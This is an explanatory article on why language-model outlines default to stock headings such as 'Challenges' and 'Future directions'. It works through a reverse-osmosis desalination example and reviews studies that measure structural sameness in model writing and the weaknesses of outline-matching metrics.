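# Generic outlines from language models: evidence, causes and remedies

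## What an outline decides, and when a heading is generic

An outline is the ordered list of headings, sometimes with a note under each, that a writer makes before drafting a text. Many systems that produce long documents have a large language model write an outline first, then write the sections from it. This method is called plan-then-write, or "outline first, write later". *A Multi-Framework Comparison of Outline Stages in Long-Form Generation with LLMs* (Song, 2026) traces it to 2018 research on story generation, and cites 2019 user studies in which planning, writing and then revising raised quality by 10 to 50 percent.

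When a language model outlines a report before writing it, the outline may be the same whatever the subject. For a report on desalination, beekeeping or the bond market, the model may propose the headings introduction, background, applications, challenges, future directions and conclusion. Such an outline makes room, before the writing starts, for padding, which is text that fills a planned section without telling the reader anything particular to the subject.

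### From request to finished text

Suppose someone asks for a 3,000-word report on reverse-osmosis desalination, which makes fresh water by forcing seawater through a membrane that holds back the salt.

*GEIS* (2026) describes a system for writing long articles. The model first restates the request's objective, audience, type of output and constraints, and spells out its assumptions about anything the user left out.

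Systems vary a good deal in how much their outlines specify for each heading. The outline prompt in *RAVEL* (2026), a framework for evaluating models as writers, requires a title and some writing points per section. *CoWriter* (2026), which describes a tool for writing together with a model, requires a heading and a one-line description, plus a check that source material supports each section. The plans in *GEIS* also include subtopics, an expected depth and places for pictures.

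Next the model drafts the text, often one section or paragraph at a time, using the matching outline entry as its instructions. Finally the system assembles the parts in the planned order and may check the result. The audit in *GEIS* covers structure, factual consistency, clarity, usefulness and fit to the audience. But *GEIS* also requires the final text to follow the planned structure, so a draft that follows a dull plan would presumably pass.

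Sometimes the reader never sees the outline. *LongWriter-Zero* (2025), for example, prompts the model to outline in a block of private reasoning before it writes the answer.

*GEIS* calls the plan a "structural contract", which is about right. The plan determines, for example, which questions the text will answer. The planner in *RH-RAG* (2026), a system that writes from a private document collection, gives every section a search query before drafting starts. The drafting stage uses that query to fetch evidence, so choosing a heading also means choosing what to look up. A query for "Challenges" will tend to return passages that list challenges. If no section covers why the salt stays behind, no query will target the reason.

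The outline also determines how much space each topic gets. SuperWriter, one of seven systems that Song compared, includes a word count for each paragraph in its plan. Even without explicit counts, dividing a 3,000-word report into six equal sections gives "Applications" 500 words, even if the technology's name already states its main application. The order of the sections determines what the reader already knows on reaching each one, as the desalination example shows.

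### Two outlines for one subject

| Stock outline | Specific outline |
|---|---|
| Introduction | Why water crosses the membrane and salt does not |
| Background | What sets the minimum energy per cubic metre |
| Applications | How membranes foul |
| Challenges | Where the brine goes |
| Future directions | |
| Conclusion | |

The right-hand column is harder to write from, because each heading obliges the writer to go and find something out.

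The solution-diffusion model is the standard explanation of why water crosses a dense polymer and salt stays behind. Water dissolves into the polymer and diffuses through it from high concentration to low. In the model's equations, water flow depends on the applied pressure minus the osmotic pressure (the pull of the salty side on the water), while salt flow depends on the difference in salt concentration. Raising the applied pressure therefore drives more water through without directly driving more salt. *Second-Pass Vessel Arrangement and Separation-Limited Operation in Two-Pass Seawater Reverse Osmosis*, a plant-modelling paper from August 2026, still uses these equations.

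In *Water transport in reverse osmosis membranes is governed by pore flow*, Wang, He and colleagues (2023) argue that the older physical picture, in which water diffuses down a concentration gradient, is wrong. They simulated water crossing a polyamide membrane 10 nanometres thick and found no concentration gradient to drive diffusion. Pressure fell steadily through the membrane, whereas the older model assumes that it stays uniform. Water moved in clusters through pores that connected only briefly. At 1,500 bar the older model predicted only about 70% of the simulated flow. They also tested solvents on real membranes. Two butanols, with molecules about 0.505 nanometres across, passed through cellulose triacetate, which has pores of about 0.65 nanometres, but not through polyamide, which has pores of about 0.5. One weakness is that the simulations began at 300 bar and the experiments stopped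 at 60, though Wang and colleagues argue that the linear relationship between flow and pressure also holds in the lower range. The heading therefore leads to an unresolved dispute, which someone filling in "Background" could miss by writing only that the membrane is semipermeable.

The energy question has a formula for an answer. *Water Desalination Using Polyelectrolyte Hydrogel* gives the least work needed per unit of fresh water as

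$$W = 2RT\left[\frac{c_f}{R_w}\ln\frac{c_b}{c_f} - c_p\ln\frac{c_b}{c_p}\right]$$

where $R$ is the gas constant, $T$ the temperature, $c_f$, $c_b$ and $c_p$ the salt concentrations of the feed, the brine and the product, and $R_w$ the recovery, meaning the share of the feed that ends up as fresh water. For ordinary seawater at 50% recovery it comes to about 1.1 kilowatt-hours per cubic metre. Nothing in the formula refers to the membrane, so no better membrane can get under that figure. Reverse osmosis actually uses 2.5 to 4.0 kilowatt-hours, and full-scale plants 3.5 to 4.5 once they treat the water before and after. The gap is worth money: *The Role of Reverse Osmosis as an Essential Desalination Technology* puts electricity at 45 to 55% of the cost of the water, with 80 to 90% of that power going to the high-pressure pump.

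Fouling happens when particles and dissolved matter settle on the membrane or in its pores. The flow drops, and the operator has to clean the membrane with chemicals or replace it.

The amount of brine depends on the recovery rate. At 50% recovery, each litre of fresh water leaves a litre of brine about twice as salty as seawater. The offshore plant in *Water management for Power-to-X offshore platforms* recovers less, around 32%. It takes in some 1,600 cubic metres of North Sea water a day, delivers 500, and returns about 1,100 to the sea along with treatment chemicals. Coastal plants also commonly discharge to the open ocean.

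The order of the sections matters here. A plant that recovers more of its feed leaves less brine, but the brine is saltier and the minimum energy the plant needs goes up. A reader who has already read the energy section can follow that trade-off in a sentence. If the brine section came first, the writer would have to explain recovery there and return to it in the energy section. By contrast, few readers would notice if "Applications" and "Challenges" swapped places.

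### The substitution test

A quick way to tell the two columns apart is to replace the subject with another and see whether the outline still fits.

If the subject changes from reverse-osmosis desalination to wind turbines, all six stock headings still fit. None of the four specific headings do, because a wind turbine has no salt to hold back and no brine to get rid of. Adding the subject's name to a stock heading doesn't make it specific, since "Challenges of reverse-osmosis desalination" can become "Challenges of wind turbines" with no other change.

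The choice of substitute topic matters. If the substitute is the French Revolution, "Applications" doesn't fit and "Future directions" looks odd, because the stock outline is really one for technologies. With a closer substitute, even specific headings can fit. "How membranes foul" works unchanged for a membrane bioreactor (a wastewater system), and "What sets the minimum energy per cubic metre" works for every way of desalinating seawater, including boiling and freezing. The U.S. Department of Energy's *Bandwidth Study on Energy Use and Potential Energy Savings Opportunities* (2017) explains that the thermodynamic minimum does not depend on the process. It depends on the feed's salt content and the recovery, and is 1.06 kilowatt-hours per cubic metre for feed at 35,000 parts per million of salt and 50% recovery, and 1.20 for feed at 45,000 and 35%.

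So specificity comes in degrees, and anyone who reports a share of "generic" headings should also report the substitutes they used. A sensible substitute is a subject of the same broad kind as the original, but one that no reader would confuse with it.

The notes attached to a heading also affect whether it is generic. "Challenges" on its own still fits if the topic changes from desalination to wind turbines, but "Challenges: fouling, brine, salt content of the feed" does not. Testing only the bare headings will therefore make a well-annotated outline look more generic than it is. A useless heading can also pass the test easily, as "Why desalination plants have blue pipes" does, because it fits almost no other topic even though hardly anybody needs that section.

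### Convention or stock section

Some headings are worth keeping even though they would still fit if the subject were changed. The main divisions of Wang and colleagues' paper are Introduction, Results, Discussion, and Materials and Methods, which would suit nearly any experimental paper. Readers expect these genre conventions because they make information easy to find. Someone who doubts the simulations, for example, knows to look for the settings under Materials and Methods. The paper's subheadings state findings, such as "Water transport is driven by pressure gradient", and would be false of most other subjects.

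The Department of Energy's desalination study has one chapter each on typical current energy use, the state of the art, the practical minimum and the thermodynamic minimum. The department applies the same four measures to chemicals, petroleum refining, iron and steel, and pulp and paper, so the chapters are entirely generic by the substitution test. But the shared template is meant to let officials compare potential savings across industries, and a custom plan for desalination would spoil that comparison.

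A better way to judge whether a heading is generic is to ask what a reader would do with the section. An introduction that explains reverse osmosis to a newcomer has an obvious use. A researcher may turn first to "Future directions" in a review of the field, but it is hard to say who would want that section in a general explainer.

A section headed "Challenges" can also have good content. *An Offline Digital-Twin-Assisted Decision-Support Framework for Dynamic RO Under Kuwait Solar-Availability Conditions* names energy use, membrane fouling, brine management and variable feed water as the remaining constraints on reverse osmosis. The first three match, or nearly match, headings in the specific outline. A writer who knows the subject could cover all four well under "Challenges", given room for more than a sentence on each. A stock heading is therefore evidence of padding but doesn't prove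 it.

Nor did language models invent this vocabulary. Amy, Ghaffour and colleagues (2017), in *Membrane-based seawater desalination*, chose the subtitle "Present and future prospects" more than five years before ChatGPT. A review from 2025 carries the title *A review of fundamentals, challenges, prospects, and emerging trends in hydrate-based desalination*, which would do for any technology with the last two words changed. (By 2025 a model may have had a hand in a title, so the older example is the safer one.)

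### Three claims that can fail separately

The complaint that language models write generic outlines combines three separate claims: that models default to stock headings, that they do so more than human writers in the same genre, and that stock headings lead to padded text. If models use stock headings only as often as human reviewers do, the problem to fix is in the genre. Rewriting stock headings would be a cosmetic change if the paragraphs under them are already fine.

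Showing that models default to stock headings requires the outlines themselves, collected from several models on many unrelated subjects after a plain request. The request should be plain because prompts often contain a pattern to copy. For example, the sample outline in *RAVEL*'s prompt opens with a section called "Introduction", with "Background, core thesis" as its points, so a model that returns the same opening may only be following the example.

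Reports on a single subject can have repetitive titles without those titles being generic. *Nomad* (Jia, Kamboj and colleagues, 2026) lists six titles of reports that OpenAI's o3-deep-research wrote from one collection of UN and WHO documents, and four of them contain the word "polycrisis". Those four titles aren't generic in the sense used here, because they wouldn't suit a report on desalination membranes. The list is also only a handful of examples, and it gives no evidence about the headings within the reports.

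Comparing model outlines with human writing requires human documents of the same type, on the same subjects and of about the same length. Without them, a high count of stock headings in model outlines could simply reflect how people write reviews. *IdeaLens* (2026), a study of how to detect AI-supplied ideas in long texts, has a suitable design. From each human-written source text, a model writes five requests for a document of the same type, ranging from one that names only the type and broad subject to one that includes the source's whole outline. Comparing the headings produced from the barest request with those of the human original would hold genre and subject fixed. The fuller requests would show how much of the human plan a request must include before the difference disappears.

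Testing the claim about padding requires an experiment that changes only the headings, keeps the model, sources and length the same, and has readers judge the drafts. Showing that stock outlines and thin texts occur together isn't enough, because a model that knows little about a subject may produce both for that reason alone. Outline scores are also no substitute for text scores. Across the seven systems that Song compared, the ranking by faithfulness of the outline agreed only moderately with the ranking by quality of the text (a rank correlation of about 0.45 to 0.58, where 1 is perfect agreement). The simplest method, a single call to the model with no planning stage, had the worst overall outline score, 2.76 out of 5 against 4.36 for SuperWriter, but it scored marginally higher than SuperWriter on one of the two overall text measures, 6.70 to 6.61 out of 10.

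Those figures are weak evidence. Song scored texts for only six samples, used the same model as writer and judge, and had the systems work backwards from existing texts, many of them novels, whereas a user would normally start from a request. Song treats the results as directional. They are still reason enough not to cite findings about outlines as findings about prose, or the reverse.

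## Evidence from finished texts: the same structure under different content

Most research on repetitive structure in model writing compares finished texts such as stories, obituaries and opinion essays. The researchers didn't ask models for outlines, so their results are limited evidence about how models outline. A fixed order of topics could come from a plan that the model forms before writing or from habits that take effect one paragraph at a time, and the finished text would look the same either way. Stories and obituaries also rarely have headings, so researchers usually can't apply the substitution test to them. And a model that gives every obituary the same structure might still write a good outline for a desalination report.

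Finished texts provide evidence on the narrower question of whether models arrange different content in the same way, and whether they do so more than people do.

### Comparing texts by the questions they answer

Arrangement is hard to measure separately from content. An obituary of a chemist and an obituary of a goalkeeper can follow the same order while sharing almost no nouns, so counting shared words misses the similarity. Embeddings have a similar weakness because they turn each text into a list of numbers in which texts on related topics get similar numbers.

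Namuduri, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *QUDSIM*, tried to get round this with an idea from linguistics called questions under discussion, in which each stretch of a text answers an unstated question. For example, "She leaves two sons" answers something like "Who survives her?" The method also borrows from semantics the view that a question stands for the set of its possible answers, so passages with different facts can answer the same question.

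GPT-4o first divides each text into segments of one topic each. It then rewrites each segment without names, places and descriptive detail, and uses the stripped version to write one or two abstract questions, such as "What legacy did the individual leave behind?" Finally, it picks out every sentence in the other text that directly answers each question.

In short stories, 58% of the questions had an answer in the other text with the details left in, and 75% did with the details removed. In obituaries, the figure was 72% both ways. A vague enough question has an answer in almost any text, so the scores mean little on their own, and the argument depends on the comparison with human writers.

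The score for a segment $S_i$ of the first text against a segment $T_j$ of the second is

$$\text{sim}(S_i \to T_j) = \frac{1}{|Q_i|}\sum_{q \in Q_i}\frac{|A_q \cap T_j|}{|A_q|}$$

where $Q_i$ is the set of questions from $S_i$, and $A_q$ is the set of sentences in the second text that answer question $q$. In words, it is the share of the answering sentences that fall in that one segment, averaged over the questions.

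Suppose a segment of one text yields two questions. Three sentences in the other text answer the first question, and two of them are in its fourth segment. Only one sentence answers the second question, and it is in a different segment. The score against the fourth segment is then (2/3 + 0)/2, or 1/3. The same calculation is then done in the opposite direction, from the fourth segment's questions to the first text. The final score, called QUDsim, is the harmonic mean of the two numbers, $2ab/(a+b)$. If the second number is 1/2, QUDsim is 0.4.

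The harmonic mean stays close to the smaller number and is zero if either is zero. A segment devoted to the family's grief therefore gets a low score against one that mentions grief only in passing. Two segments count as aligned if their score is above 0.20, a cut-off that Namuduri and colleagues set using a fifth of their human-annotated data.

### Ninety model texts and ten human ones

The collection has 30 texts each from GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Flash. They are obituaries, blog posts, and short stories written from prompts on r/WritingPrompts, a Reddit forum for amateur fiction. Half of the texts come from slightly altered prompts. For example, a boy who pretends to be an astronaut pretends to be a pirate instead. The ten human texts are New York Times obituaries and Reddit stories, with no blog posts.

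One story prompt makes the writer the head of NASA, who has to explain to the incoming president why it is a secret that the Earth is flat. In an altered version, the secret is that the Earth is the centre of the solar system. Gemini's two stories differ in their names and cosmologies, but in both, the NASA chief faces the president-elect across a mahogany desk, reveals the secret, warns of religious upheaval and social collapse if it gets out, and leaves the new president with the burden of keeping it. GPT-4o's flat-Earth story has much the same plot.

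The human-written story has no such revelation scene. Its administrator recalls a prank that two drunken scientists invented in a Houston bar during the Mercury programme, and that NASA has since played on one president after another. Ford believed it, Reagan laughed it off, and the story ends as the administrator asks the next president for a private word. So the prompt did not require a revelation scene across the desk.

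To test how well QUDsim detects such similarities, six linguistics students did the answering step by hand. Two students worked on each item, and only sentences that both chose counted. QUDsim had an F1 score of 0.38 against the resulting alignments. F1 combines the share of reported matches that are correct with the share of correct matches found, and a perfect score is 1. Embedding similarity scored 0.29 and single-word overlap 0.30. Ratings by a small model, GPT-4o-mini, of how alike two segments were scored 0.36, nearly as high as QUDsim.

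That result is modest, since about six in ten of the alignments QUDsim reported were not ones the students had found. People also find the task hard. The segments that two students picked overlapped by only 0.56 on average, and GPT-4o's picks overlapped with theirs by 0.62. The students were also answering questions GPT-4o had written, so their work checks the matching but not whether the questions capture the structure of a text.

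Namuduri and colleagues looked for shared order by counting templates, which are runs of consecutive segments in one text that align, in sequence, with a run in another. The averages are consistent with 15 pairs of texts for each pair of models and 10 for each model paired with the human writers. The totals in the last column are based on these numbers of pairs.

| Writers compared | Two-segment templates per pair of texts | Implied total |
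|---|---|---|
| Claude and GPT-4o | 1.20 | 18 in 15 pairs |
| Gemini and GPT-4o | 1.00 | 15 in 15 pairs |
| Claude and human | 0.90 | 9 in 10 pairs |
| Claude and Gemini | 0.80 | 12 in 15 pairs |
| GPT-4o and human | 0.40 | 4 in 10 pairs |
| Gemini and human | 0.30 | 3 in 10 pairs |

According to the paper's summary, models resemble one another more than they resemble people, but Claude shares slightly more templates with the human writers than with Gemini. The totals are so small that two or three extra matches would reorder the middle of the table. The blog posts may also bias the comparison, because they appear only in the comparisons between models and their prompts specify the content in more detail than the other prompts do.

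The templates are also short compared with a model text, which has about six segments. Runs of three segments appeared about four times in every 15 pairs of texts from different models (0.27 per pair), and runs of four appeared once or twice. Two models given the same prompt thus tend to share one run of two topics in the same order rather than a whole plan.

Those counts compare texts written from the same prompt, so shared content could account for some of the shared order. The altered prompts are a better test because they change the content. With these prompts, texts by different models about different things still aligned more than New York Times obituaries of different people did. GPT-4o repeated itself the most in both obituaries and stories. Claude was more formulaic than Gemini in obituaries but less so in stories. The only human texts in this comparison were a handful of obituaries.

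The most awkward problem is that the human texts are longer, averaging 1,216 words, or about ten segments, against 455 words and about six segments for the model texts. The overall similarity of two texts is the harmonic mean of the shares of segments matched in each text. If all six segments of a model text match one human segment each, four human segments are left over, so the shares are 1 and 0.6 and the similarity cannot exceed 0.75. Two model texts of equal length can reach 1. Namuduri and colleagues acknowledge that length may explain part of the difference. Length could also have the opposite effect in the template counts, since a longer text offers more places for a two-segment run to match.

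GPT-4o was one of the three models that wrote the texts, and it also did the segmenting and questioning used to compare them. The analysis found that the other two models most resembled GPT-4o. It would need to be repeated with a different model doing the segmenting and questioning to show how much this dual role matters.

### Repeated plot elements

*Echoes in AI* (2025) measures something closer to content. Xu, Jojic and colleagues gave GPT-4 the first part of a very short Kafka story in which a man lost in a strange town asks a policeman the way. In Kafka's ending, the policeman tells him to give it up and turns away. None of GPT-4's 100 continuations resembled that. In 50 of them the policeman said to take the second left, in 18 he said the second right, and 16 used a bakery as a landmark. Any one of these endings would pass as reasonable writing, and the repetition is visible only to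 someone who reads many of them, which most users never do.

To put a number on this, the researchers cut a story after each segment of 30 or 50 words and had a model write 20 alternative continuations from each cut. GPT-4 then judged whether a continuation contained a plot development like the one in a given later segment. The share that did is $p_{i,j}$, the echo rate of segment $i$ when the model has read only the first $j$ segments. The segment's score, which they call Sui Generis, is

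$$SG_i = \frac{-\sum_{j=1}^{i-1} \lambda^j \log p_{i,j}}{\sum_{j=1}^{i-1} \lambda^j}, \qquad \lambda = 0.9$$

A high score means that the model rarely produces that development on its own. The weights $\lambda^j$ shrink as $j$ grows, so an echo lowers the score more if the model was given only the opening.

Across 100 stories, half from r/WritingPrompts and half television plot summaries, human segments scored well above segments by GPT-4 and LLaMA-3. A model is bound to predict its own stories well, so Xu and colleagues also scored LLaMA-3's stories against continuations by GPT-4. On 40 stories, this raised the scores by only 0.6 for the plot summaries and 1.6 for the Reddit prompts, while human stories scored more than 6 points above LLaMA-3's, so the two models were using largely the same plot developments.

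That gap of 6 could come from fairly small differences in the number of echoes. The logarithm of zero is undefined, so the calculation must replace zero echoes with some small number. In the published example, the top score of 13.82 is what one in a million would give, and the low score of 3.00 is what one echo in 20 would give. If the calculation does replace zero with one in a million, going from no echoes to one lowers the score by almost 11 points. Still, across 159 segments, the scores correlated at 0.55 with how surprising four human judges found each segment.

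The study compares many model endings with only one human ending per story, and in the opening example Kafka wrote the human ending. If a hundred people continued that story, a fair number might also have the policeman tell the man to turn left at the bakery.

These echoes are evidence of stock content more than of stock structure, because they recur in different places and not always in the same order. Similarly, every draft of a report on desalination might mention rising populations and climate change somewhere, whatever its headings.

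### Newer models

No one seems to have rerun QUDsim on the models of 2026. The closest test is in *Do Large Language Models Always Tell The Same Stories?* (D K and Hatzel, 2026), which uses a different measure but fixes two of the faults above. It takes 44 prompts from r/WritingPrompts with several human stories for each, all between 200 and 300 words, so length no longer separates human stories from model stories. Each human story can also be compared with another human story written for the same prompt.

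In their test, a judge compares two candidate stories with a reference story and picks the one whose narrative is closer to the reference. An average candidate wins half the time. When the reference was by Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.2 or most of the other models, a second story by the same model won between 80% and 90% of the time. When a person had written the reference, another person's story won only 30.8% of the time.

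The first figure compares a model with itself and the second compares two different people, so they are not quite comparable. One novelist's stories would presumably resemble each other more than they resemble a stranger's. But the result holds for different models too. Human annotators judged a smaller set and found a story by a second model closer to the reference than a human story 91.1% of the time. They made only 28 comparisons, but automatic scoring of more than 50,000 pointed the same way. The study's measure of narrative similarity combines themes, actions and outcomes, so it can't show how much of the likeness comes from order and how much from subject matter.

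Opinion essays separate structure from content more cleanly. For *Argument Collapse*, Kim, Chang and colleagues (2026) collected 1,487 human contributions to debates in the New York Times and Boston Review, and had five models write 23,381 essays on the same questions. A model then labelled every paragraph by its role in the argument, such as thesis, support, concession or proposal. In the New York Times debates, a support paragraph led straight to a proposal 29.4% of the time in model essays and 12.3% in human ones. In the longer Boston Review essays, the figures were 17.7% and 7.2%. Human writers more often followed support with more support.

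The best evidence so far that a model can change its content while keeping the same structure comes from a prompt that asked for a set of essays differing as widely as possible in their claims, supporting arguments and flow of argument. With a plain prompt, only 3.4% of the models' main arguments were unique within a debate, compared with 65.3% for people. When the prompt asked for variety, the share rose to 45% for GPT and 82% for Gemini, which is above the human level. The structure changed little. Models still opened with a thesis more often than people did, and 89.7% of their paragraphs were straight argumentation, compared with 71.5% for human writers, who mixed in more explanation.

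Editors invited the human contributors to these debates, presumably to get different positions, so the human figure for unique arguments is probably higher than it would be for essays by random members of the public. The editors' choice of contributors is less likely to have affected how early each one makes a proposal.

Tying everything up at the end, which readers often complain about in model essays, is also common in human ones. In *Saying More Than They Know* (2026), 76.0% of model essays ended in a resolution, compared with 66.7% and 69.3% of the essays by two groups of human writers, a difference well within chance. Argumentative essays tend to end that way. The models were more likely than the human writers to end on an open question, at 24.0% against 8.0% and 2.7%. The paper suggests that phrases such as "remains an open question" may themselves be a learned surface pattern.

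*Creative Convergence or Imitation?* (2026) had several models, including DeepSeek and Doubao, continue the same opening passage of a story in Chinese. It too found that the models arranged plot events more rigidly than human authors do. The paper attributes this to the models' inability to understand what plot events are for, but the continuations alone are not enough to support that claim.

Other evidence suggests that models are not all settling into one shared style. *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (Qiu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) compared models released between 2024 and 2026 on 25 measures. Among the measures that changed significantly, answers by one model to the same prompt grew more alike on 17 of 22, while answers by different models grew further apart on 14 of 21. Models converged in how they use lists and break up paragraphs but diverged in length, and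 whether an answer has headers still depends a good deal on which model wrote it.

That study's measures of structure record whether an answer has headers but not their wording, so "Challenges" and "How membranes foul" would count as the same. It also has no human texts, and most of the models are small. Still, it suggests that any stock frame may belong partly to one model and not to language models in general. Someone who gets all their reports from that model would still see the frame repeated.

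### What Wikipedia's editors have noticed

Encyclopedia articles have headings, so the experience of Wikipedia's editors is more relevant to outlines than the studies of fiction are. Wikipedia's advice page on signs of AI writing, by a group of volunteers who find and clean up such text, has an entry called "Outline-like conclusions about challenges and future prospects".

The entry describes a formula for sections headed "Challenges". Such a section opens by saying that the subject, despite its merits, faces several challenges, and ends on a vaguely positive note or with speculation about initiatives that might help. It usually comes at the end of an article with a rigid outline, sometimes beside a separate section on future prospects. A passage added to the Panama Canal article in March 2025 begins "Despite its success, the Panama Canal faces challenges" and ends with investments that could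 keep the canal relevant to world trade. Other examples follow the same formula for pyroelectric materials, an Afghan television station and a suburb of Chennai. Swapping the subjects would leave most of the wording intact. The editors count only the formula as a sign, not every mention of a challenge.

The October 2026 version of the page keeps the entry and doesn't mark it as out of date. However, the entry isn't on the page's list of the most common signs in new text that month, which has leftover formatting code, machine-written edit summaries, disclaimers about the availability of sources, vague statements that one thing is "associated with" another, and heavy emphasis on press coverage. The entry also has fewer recent examples, with four from 2023 and 2024, three from 2025 and one from July 2026.

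That last example, from a draft on Spanish fashion, also differs from the others because the text under its generic heading is more specific. The section is called "Sociology, sustainability, and future challenges" and ends on a hopeful note about the coming decades, but it also names a textile research centre in the Valencian Community and the recycling and dyeing processes the centre works on. Those details would need checking, but they would make no sense in an article about the Panama Canal.

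The page is a field guide and doesn't count how many machine-written or human-written articles have a "Challenges" section, so it isn't evidence of a decline. Editors also collect examples from text they already suspect, so a formula that helps them spot such text will turn up in what they collect. The page also says that a section called "Awards and recognition" is "nearly ubiquitous" in AI-generated articles and much rarer in human ones, which may well be true, but it gives no numbers for this either.

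One of the older examples looks like part of an outline published by mistake. In January 2024 someone added a passage on future challenges to the encyclopedia's article on hydrocarbon economies. It includes the sentence "This section would speculate on potential developments". A planner puts this kind of note under a heading for the drafter to act on, but here it was published before anyone had written the speculation.

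## Evidence from outlines: comparing model plans with human ones

Much of the research comparing model outlines with human ones uses academic literature reviews, which computer scientists call surveys. Human surveys are numerous and have headings, so a researcher can give a model the title of a published survey and compare the two outlines. The drawback is that human surveys also have many stock sections.

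### Counting template words

Zhu, Feng and colleagues (2023), in *Hierarchical Catalogue Generation for Literature Review*, came close to counting stock headings directly. They collected the outlines of 7,637 surveys and reviews from the preprint site arXiv. The outlines averaged 27 headings, on up to three levels. They used the 4,507 outlines in computer science for their experiments and kept a tenth of these for testing.

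One of their measures, the Catalogue Quality Estimate or CQE, relies on a list of about thirty template words, among them "introduction", "background", "method", "application", "challenge", "future" and "conclusion". The paper defines CQE in words, which amount to

$$\text{CQE} = 100 \times \frac{\text{template words in the headings}}{\text{all words in the headings}}$$

CQE measures the share of template words, not the share of template headings. The human outlines scored 11.1% and ChatGPT's outlines (gpt-3.5-turbo, 2023) scored 13.2%. Smaller models that Zhu and colleagues trained on human outlines scored between 16.9% and 29.1%.

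The gap between ChatGPT and the human authors is small. Human outlines in the collection average about 103 words, so two percentage points amount to roughly two extra template words per outline. The paper gives no margin of error for the difference, and the model tested is now more than three years old.

CQE can also rank outlines the wrong way round, and an example in the paper shows how. These are the top-level headings of a human survey of large language models (LLMs), next to those gpt-3.5-turbo proposed for the same title:

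| Human survey | gpt-3.5-turbo |
|---|---|
| Introduction | Introduction |
| Overview | Development of LLMs |
| Resources of LLMs | Types of LLMs |
| Pre-training | Applications of LLMs |
| Adaptation Tuning of LLMs | Challenges of LLMs |
| Utilization | Future Directions |
| Capacity Evaluation | Conclusion |
| Conclusion | |

If the subject changes from language models to blockchains, every heading in the right-hand column still fits. In the left-hand column "Pre-training" and "Adaptation Tuning" don't. (Most of the others do, which is a warning about how specific human outlines really are.)

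But applying the word list to both outlines, subheadings included, gives 6 template words out of 28 (21%) for the human outline and 5 out of 33 (15%) for the model's. The subheadings "Data Collection" and "Summary and Discussion" raise the human outline's share. In the model's outline, "Development" and "Types" don't count because they aren't on the list, and subheadings such as "N-gram Models" lower the share by adding other words. This is only one pair of outlines, and Zhu and colleagues chose it to show a model doing badly, so we can't tell from it how often the measure goes wrong.

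The opposite error happens too. A heading as specific as "domain weighting methods" counts as one-third template because "methods" is on the list. An outline can also be useless without containing any template words. When asked for an outline on social bots, Galactica, an earlier model trained on scientific papers, produced the heading "Automation by Humans" more than ten times in a row, and none of those words is on the list.

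It is harder to explain why the trained models used more template words than ChatGPT or the human authors. They were trained on thousands of human outlines and were given the abstracts of the papers that each survey cites. One plausible reason is that the training outlines have stock headings in common, so a model that cannot confidently predict what a survey contains can always use those.

Across nine systems, those that used a higher share of template words matched the human outlines less closely in second-level headings (a correlation of −0.78) and third-level headings (−0.83). Zhu and colleagues conclude that knowledge of the subject is found mainly at these lower levels. A model that can't fill them in produces a mostly generic outline.

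They also measured how close each outline was to the human one by the least amount of inserting, deleting and changing needed to turn one into the other. On a scale where 100 means identical, their best trained model scored 34.1 and ChatGPT scored 28.0. But the trained model also had a higher template share than ChatGPT, 16.9% against 13.2%. So one system's outlines can be both closer to the human ones and more generic than another's.

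A worked example in the paper suggests how that can happen. A human survey of domain adaptation in machine translation (getting a translation system to cope with, say, medical text) has a section called "future directions" with four subheadings, including "domain specific dictionary incorporation" and "multilingual and multi-domain adaptation". The generated outline ends with a similar stock heading, "conclusion and future directions", but has nothing under it. The measure puts the two headings at a distance of 0.18, where 1 means no match, so they count as nearly the same, while the four subheadings count as missing.

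### Which headings match

A more common way to compare outlines is to count the headings they share. Bao, Nayeem and colleagues (2026) did this in *SurveyAgent-HKA* for their own system and six others, five of which they tested on computer-science surveys. Their system sorts the papers it finds into six groups by topic and drafts an outline from summaries of the groups. It then revises that outline using ten human outlines from related surveys as examples.

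A heading counts as a match if its embedding similarity to a heading in the human survey is above 0.8. The score is

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{matched headings}}{\text{human headings} + \text{generated headings}}$$

On 20 computer-science surveys, the system scored 38.43% for first-level headings, or 38.53% according to one sentence in the paper. For second-level headings, it scored 33.42% in the detailed outline analysis but 22.17% in the main results table, and the paper doesn't explain the difference.

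The percentages are based on few headings, as the human surveys averaged only 7.4 first-level headings. The number of matches per survey is each system's precision (the share of its headings that match) multiplied by the number of headings it wrote. The last row of the table is a hypothetical outline with only two headings.

| System | Headings written | Matches per survey (calculated) | First-level F1 |
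|---|---|---|---|
| Naive-RAG | 5.0 | 1.8 | 29.35% |
| AutoSurvey | 5.3 | 2.1 | 33.07% |
| SurveyForge | 8.2 | 2.6 | 33.30% |
| DeepResearch | 5.4 | 2.2 | 34.37% |
| SurveyX | 7.8 | 2.8 | 36.84% |
| SurveyAgent-HKA | 7.0 | 2.8 | 38.43% |
| "Introduction" and "Conclusion" only | 2 | 2.0 | 42.6% |

The best system matched fewer than three headings per survey, and two of those could be "Introduction" and "Conclusion". Bao and colleagues removed sections such as references and acknowledgements before scoring, but kept introductions and conclusions.

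If every human survey has a heading close enough to each of the two headings in the hypothetical outline, that outline beats all six systems in the table without any information about the subject. Even if a fifth of the surveys had no heading close enough to "Conclusion", it would score 38.3%, about level with the best system.

The position of the matches also suggests that some of them are stock sections. Bao and colleagues divided each generated outline into four equal parts and found that most of the matching first-level headings were at the beginning and the end. They attribute this to the standard sections that surveys share across disciplines, such as "Introduction" and "Conclusion". The paper doesn't list the matching headings, so it doesn't show how many were stock, but stock sections usually go in those places.

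The matching second-level headings were more often in the middle. The best system wrote about 20 second-level headings per survey and matched between four and six of them, depending on which of the two published scores is right. Those matches are better evidence that a model knows the subject, since few surveys share standard wording at that level. This agrees with what Zhu and colleagues found, and it means that anyone who looks only at an outline's top-level headings is judging its most generic part.

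These results may not hold for current models, because the 2026 paper's own system ran on Claude 3.5 Haiku and GPT-4o mini, two small models from 2024. The human outline also isn't always better. Five doctoral students compared ten of the generated surveys with human ones and generally preferred the human versions, but one student preferred the generated structure for a survey on speeding up language models and called the human one too flat.

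### How heading recall flatters a stock outline

Heading recall, the share of human headings that a model's outline matches, is even easier to inflate than F1 because it doesn't penalize extra headings. Suppose a human outline has eight headings, four of them stock, and a model's outline matches only those four. Its recall is 50%, which looks like a fair grasp of the subject. If the scorer first removes the stock headings from the human outline, recall drops to zero.

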